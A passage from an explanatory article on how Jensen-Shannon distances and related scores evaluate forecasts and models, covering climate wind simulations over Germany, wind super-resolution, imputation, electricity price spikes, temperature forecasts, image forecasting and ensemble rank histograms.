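| Fine-scale wind maps | Predicted and reference values in one grid cell at one moment | Wind speeds | No |
| Filled gaps | Filled values and the values before the gap | Traffic counts | No |
| Price spikes | Hours picked by a model and hours with large spikes | Hours of the day or months | Partly |
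| Extreme temperatures | Forecast and true probabilities at each point of the year | Temperatures | Yes |
| Forecasts drawn as images | Predicted and actual image columns at each time step | Heights in the image | Yes |
| Ensemble forecasts | Ranks of the true values and a flat histogram | Ranks | Usually |

### Why climate models need a score without dates

A weather forecast starts from the observed state of the atmosphere. Morelli (2024), in *The Impact of the Spatial Resolution of Wind Data*, notes that this starting state stops being useful after two weeks at most, because small errors in it grow so quickly. Climate simulations of the recent past begin in 1850 and receive the greenhouse gas concentrations, solar radiation and volcanic eruptions of the period, but not its weather observations. Apart from the season, the simulated weather of 3 March 2010 therefore has no connection with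 the real weather of that day. The simulations can be compared with measurements by their averages, trends and distributions, but not time step by time step.

A pointwise error could even favour the wrong model. If simulated and reference winds are unrelated, the expected squared error is the sum of their variances plus the square of the bias. In Morelli's data for Germany, the reference winds have a mean of 5.19 metres per second and a variance of 11.34. The Japanese model MIROC6 has a mean of only 2.58 and a variance of 2.90, which would give an RMSE of 4.6. The fine-grid version of the German model MPI-ESM1.2 has a nearly correct mean of 5.23 and a variance of 13.12, but its RMSE would be 4.9. MIROC6 would score better because its winds vary so little. In practice, shared seasons and geography create some correlation between simulated and reference winds, and a correlation above about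 0.26 would give the better model the lower RMSE.

### Ten simulations of German wind

Morelli tested whether climate models with finer grids give better wind distributions for estimating wind power decades ahead. The study compared ten simulations from seven institutes with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for a rectangle around Germany from 2005 to 2015. Three of the models had both a coarse and a fine version. Morelli took one wind speed every six hours at every grid point and multiplied it by about 1.4 to estimate the wind at 100 metres, a typical turbine height. The wind speed histograms had 35 bins from 0 to 30 metres per second, each about 0.86 wide.

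The results table in the thesis labels the scores "JS Div.", but the formula takes the square root of the divergence, so they are Jensen-Shannon distances. The next table gives their squares, which are the divergences. Wasserstein distances and means are in metres per second.

| Climate model | Distance | JSD | Wasserstein distance | Mean wind (ERA5: 5.19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI-ESM1.2, fine | 0.042 | 0.002 | 0.21 | 5.23 |
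| MPI-ESM1.2, coarse | 0.068 | 0.005 | 0.57 | 5.75 |
| EC-Earth3 | 0.074 | 0.005 | 0.30 | 5.49 |
| HadGEM3, coarse | 0.077 | 0.006 | 0.33 | 5.25 |
| HadGEM3, fine | 0.079 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 5.34 |
| NorESM2, fine | 0.107 | 0.011 | 0.59 | 5.71 |
| NorESM2, coarse | 0.124 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 5.80 |
| IPSL-CM6A | 0.126 | 0.016 | 0.78 | 4.41 |
| CMCC-CM2 | 0.128 | 0.016 | 1.01 | 4.18 |
| MIROC6 | 0.355 | 0.126 | 2.61 | 2.58 |

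MIROC6 has winds about half as strong as the reference, with half the spread. Its JSD of 0.126 is slightly higher than the JSD between a normal distribution and the same distribution shifted by one standard deviation.

Both distances rank the same models first and last, but they order the middle ones differently. The coarse MPI-ESM1.2 is second by the Jensen-Shannon distance and fifth by the Wasserstein distance. Its winds are generally too strong, so many values would have to move fairly far, which increases the Wasserstein distance. EC-Earth3 has too many values at some speeds and too few at others close by. These local differences all add to the JSD, but they add little to the Wasserstein distance because the values need to move only a short way.

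The differences in the middle of the table may also be noise. With 35 bins, the sampling floor would equal the best model's JSD if each data set contained about 4,800 independent values, or 1.3 a day for the whole of Germany. The true number is hard to know because winds at neighbouring hours and places are correlated. Morelli compared several runs of the same model that started from different conditions and found relatively small differences between them. Comparing such runs, like comparing two measured years, is a better guide to the noise than the formula for the sampling floor.

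Grid size explained only 11 per cent of the variation in the distances, and the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Morelli concluded that the choice of model matters more than its resolution, except for extreme winds. The highest wind speed in HadGEM3 rose from 29.5 metres per second in the coarse version to 32.4 in the fine one, closer to the 34.3 in ERA5, but the Jensen-Shannon distance increased slightly. The few hours with such winds contribute almost nothing to the score, and the histogram stops at 30 metres per second. This hardly matters for wind power, because the turbine in the study shuts down at about 25.

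Morelli also converted the winds into power at the sites of real German turbines, using the power curve of one common turbine. The fine MPI-ESM1.2 overestimated total power by 10.6 per cent, an error that could matter to a planner, although its JSD was only 0.002 and its mean wind was within 1 per cent of the reference. The error probably arose because its winds vary slightly too much and power rises steeply with wind speed.

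IPSL-CM6A had the next smallest error in power, an underestimate of 13.9 per cent, but ranked eighth by the Jensen-Shannon distance. Moving the winds from the model grids to the turbine sites raised the mean by 7 per cent in IPSL-CM6A but by only 1 per cent in ERA5, which partly hid the model's underestimate of the wind. Morelli prefers to judge the whole distribution because another turbine could change the ranking by power. A planner who already knows the turbine and the sites has less reason to do this and could compare the power estimates directly.

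Pooling all of Germany can also hide regional errors that cancel out. The 2013 ranking of climate models by Thorarinsdottir and colleagues avoided this by comparing each grid box separately. A low score shows only that a model is close to ERA5. According to research that Morelli cites, ERA5 leads to overestimates of wind power in flat country and underestimates in hilly country.

### Wind speeds within a single grid cell

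A climate model may give a single wind speed for a cell 100 kilometres wide, although the real wind differs between ridges and valleys. In *Statistical treatment of convolutional neural network super-resolution of inland surface wind*, Getter, Bessac and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to fill in this detail. The networks used winds averaged over cells of 25, 48 or 100 kilometres to predict winds on a 3-kilometre grid. The reference was a detailed simulation of 40 days in early 2020, so this study also compared one model with another.

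Getter and colleagues pooled values from different places at the same moment. For each 100-kilometre cell, they compared the distribution of roughly 1,000 predicted values with that of the reference values. They reported the Jensen-Shannon distance and gave its range as 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms. Each chart summarises 50 distances, from five cells at ten moments. They picked the cells by pointwise error, from the lowest to the highest, so the distances are not a random sample.

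The networks generally had lower distances than ordinary interpolation. At each grid size, networks that also received a terrain map had the lowest median distance. Adding the time of day made the results slightly worse. The networks often matched the reference distribution better than a mixture of Weibull curves (a standard shape for wind speeds), even though Getter and colleagues had fitted those curves directly to the reference values.

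A network that put the strong winds in the wrong valley would have the same Jensen-Shannon distance as one that put them in the right valley. The study therefore also reports the average percentage error at each point. Over the United States, the networks with terrain had a median error of 4.1 per cent when they started from 25-kilometre winds and 7.5 per cent when they started from 100-kilometre winds, compared with about 34 per cent for interpolation in both cases. The networks did less well in eastern Asia, a region they had not been trained on. There, the network with terrain and time of day had a median error of 47 per cent when it started from 100-kilometre winds, compared with 39 per cent for interpolation. For the United States, the two kinds of score did not always favour the same inputs. For networks that started from 48-kilometre winds, adding time of day to terrain lowered the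 median percentage error slightly, from 7.0 to 6.8 per cent, but raised the Jensen-Shannon distances.

### Filling a gap when the true values are missing

An analyst who fills a gap left by a failed instrument has no true values to check the estimates against. Farjallah, Selim and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Missing Data Imputation for Time Series Without Ground Truth*, propose comparing the filled values with the values just before the gap, using the JSD or the Wasserstein distance. They aim to repair records from mobile phone networks, but they tested the idea on almost complete traffic counts from Madrid and Brussels. They deleted 100 stretches of 2 to 48 hours, filled them by five methods, and compared the two scores with the RMSE and the mean absolute error, which they computed from the deleted values.

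By all four scores, the best method in Madrid was a neural network with a memory, and the best in Brussels was a method based on decision trees. Polynomial interpolation and a simple statistical model did badly by all four, especially in long gaps. Farjallah and colleagues conclude that the JSD and the Wasserstein distance are reliable substitutes when the true values are missing.

This conclusion depends on the missing values having the same distribution as the earlier ones. Farjallah and colleagues support the assumption with a chart in which the two distributions look alike for gaps of the same length, but it can fail badly for a single gap. Suppose a street has about 1,000 cars an hour by day and 100 by night, and its counter fails for the 12 night hours. If the analyst uses the previous 12 hours as the reference, a perfect reconstruction of the night has a JSD of ln 2, while a copy of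 the daytime counts has a JSD of 0. Using the same hours of earlier days as the reference would avoid this, though weekends, holidays and road closures would still make the distributions differ.

The assumption is least safe when the event that caused the gap also changed the values. If a storm breaks a wind gauge, the missing hours are windier than the hours before. A method that correctly fills in the storm's wind speeds would then score worse than one that leaves the storm out.

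Scores for short gaps are also very noisy. A six-hour gap in an hourly record has only six values, and with ten bins the formula for the sampling floor gives 0.375, more than half the maximum score, although the approximation is rough for so few values. Averaging over 100 gaps makes the score steadier but does not remove this bias. The test by Farjallah and colleagues therefore shows that the score can rank methods of very different quality over many gaps, but not that it can pick the best reconstruction of one particular gap, which is what an analyst with an incomplete record needs.

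### Hours picked by an electricity price model

In New York's wholesale electricity market, traders can buy or sell power a day ahead and reverse the trade at the real-time price. *Trading Electrons* (Hubert, Lolas and Sircar, 2026) presents a model built to predict the hours in which the two prices differ sharply. A positive spike is an hour when the day-ahead price is at least $5 per megawatt-hour above the real-time price, and a negative spike is an hour when it is at least $30 below. The model trades only when its confidence is very high, so it acts on about 4 to 5 per cent of the spikes.

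Hubert and colleagues used the JSD, in nats, to check whether the model picks the important spikes. The table gives the scores for 2022 to 2025.

| Hours picked for | JSD from the largest spikes | JSD from all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Negative spikes | 0.039 (largest 20%) | 0.094 |
| Positive spikes | 0.061 (largest 5%) | 0.116 |

They conclude that the picked hours resemble the largest spikes more than ordinary hours. But the distributions they plot show how the hours are spread across the day and the year, not how often each price occurs. They do not state whether the JSDs compare the hour-of-day or the month-of-year distributions. Either way, the score measures part of the timing and ignores the size of the price difference, whereas a pooled comparison of prices ignores timing.

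A low JSD here means that the model trades at the times of day, or in the months, when large spikes are common. A model that traded at 5 p.m. on random summer days could also have a low JSD. The model's inputs include the hour and the month, and it could learn much of this pattern from those two alone. The share of picks that turned out to be spikes is better evidence of skill. It was about 30 per cent for negative spikes, which occurred in fewer than 5 per cent of all hours, and 77 per cent for positive spikes, which occurred in about 35 per cent of hours.

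### Forecast densities of extreme temperatures

Shang and Xu (2020), in *Functional time series forecasting of extreme values*, forecast a probability curve for the maximum temperature on each day of the coming year. They applied their method to 120 years of measurements from Sydney. Because the true probability curve for a real day is unknown, they measured accuracy only on simulated data, where they had chosen the curve themselves. They computed the JSD between the forecast and true curves at each of 30 points in the year and averaged the results. A forecast that put summer temperatures in the wrong months would score badly, even if its temperatures pooled over the whole year had the correct distribution.

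The published scores run from 0.18 to 2.51, so they cannot all be ordinary JSDs, which never exceed ln 2 (about 0.69). The printed formula uses the sum of the two curves in place of their average, but that would lower each score by ln 2, so it cannot explain the high values. A program that added up the heights of the curves without multiplying by the spacing between points could produce them. The table also lists the sum of the two KL divergences, which is often smaller than the listed JSD when it should always be at least four times as large, another sign of an error. Both columns rank the three forecasting methods in the same order in all three simulations, so the ranking may still be right.

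Shang and Xu also use the formula to choose the size of their model. To do this, they enter the observed temperatures and forecast medians directly, day by day, as if they were probabilities. The result is a kind of pointwise error, for the same reason as when a user gives SciPy two raw series.

### Training a network on image columns

In *Visual Time Series Forecasting*, Cohen, Sood and colleagues (2021) turn a series into an 80 × 80 pixel image of its graph and train a neural network to draw the continuation. Each column is one time step, and its brightness values add up to 1, so it works as a probability distribution over heights. The network learns by minimising the sum of the JSDs between the predicted and actual columns.

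In an example from the paper, the actual column is (0.01, 0.10, 0.75, 0.13, 0.01) and the predicted column is (0.02, 0.63, 0.20, 0.12, 0.03). The predicted peak is one pixel away from the actual peak, and the JSD is 0.196. A miss of ten pixels would bring the JSD close to ln 2, and a miss of thirty would hardly raise it further. A delayed copy of a wave would score badly in most columns, even though its pooled JSD is 0.

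For a noisy artificial series, three methods had the same average percentage error, but the image network had a JSD of 0.257 and the other two had 0.543 and 0.556. Cohen and colleagues consider the image-based scores more consistent than the usual numerical ones. But the comparison favours their network, because it was trained to minimise the JSD and can spread its prediction over several pixels. The other methods predict one number per time step, which the researchers converted into an image. On stock prices, the network's JSD of 0.511 was worse than the 0.475 of a random-walk forecast, which repeats the last price.

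Since each column contains only one observed value, training on the JSD may also make the network overconfident, like the forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent but states 82 per cent.

### How flat a rank histogram is

An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, for the same moment. Their spread should reflect the uncertainty. To check this, forecasters record where the true value ranks among the members. With 64 members there are 65 possible ranks. If the ensemble represents the uncertainty correctly, each rank is equally likely, so a histogram of the ranks is flat. If the members are too similar, the true value falls below or above all of them too often, and the histogram is U-shaped.

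Yasuda and Onishi (2025), in *Probabilistic Super-Resolution for Urban Micrometeorology via a Schrödinger Bridge*, measured the flatness of a rank histogram by its Jensen-Shannon distance from a perfectly flat one. They compared two neural networks that turn coarse temperature maps of central Tokyo on very hot days into maps with 5-metre detail. The first, a diffusion model, starts from random noise, and the second, a Schrödinger bridge, starts from the coarse map. The true values came from a detailed simulation.

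The distance was 0.186 for the bridge and 0.238 for the diffusion model. If the logarithms are natural and the only fault was that too many true values lay outside the ensemble's range, about 19 and 25 per cent of them would have lain outside. The correct share is 2 out of 65, or 3 per cent. Both ensembles therefore varied too little, as Yasuda and Onishi also conclude from the shape of the histograms.

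Each network was trained five times from different random starting points. The average distances were 0.189 and 0.234, a difference of more than three times its standard error. The ratio of the ensemble's spread to its error, a more common check, separated the networks less clearly. The ratios were 0.657 and 0.641, where 1 is ideal.

This distance does not measure how often each temperature occurs or how accurate the predictions are. An ensemble of random past temperatures would also have a flat rank histogram if the climate were stable. The CRPS, which depends on both accuracy and spread, was 0.140 degrees for the bridge and 0.151 for the diffusion model.
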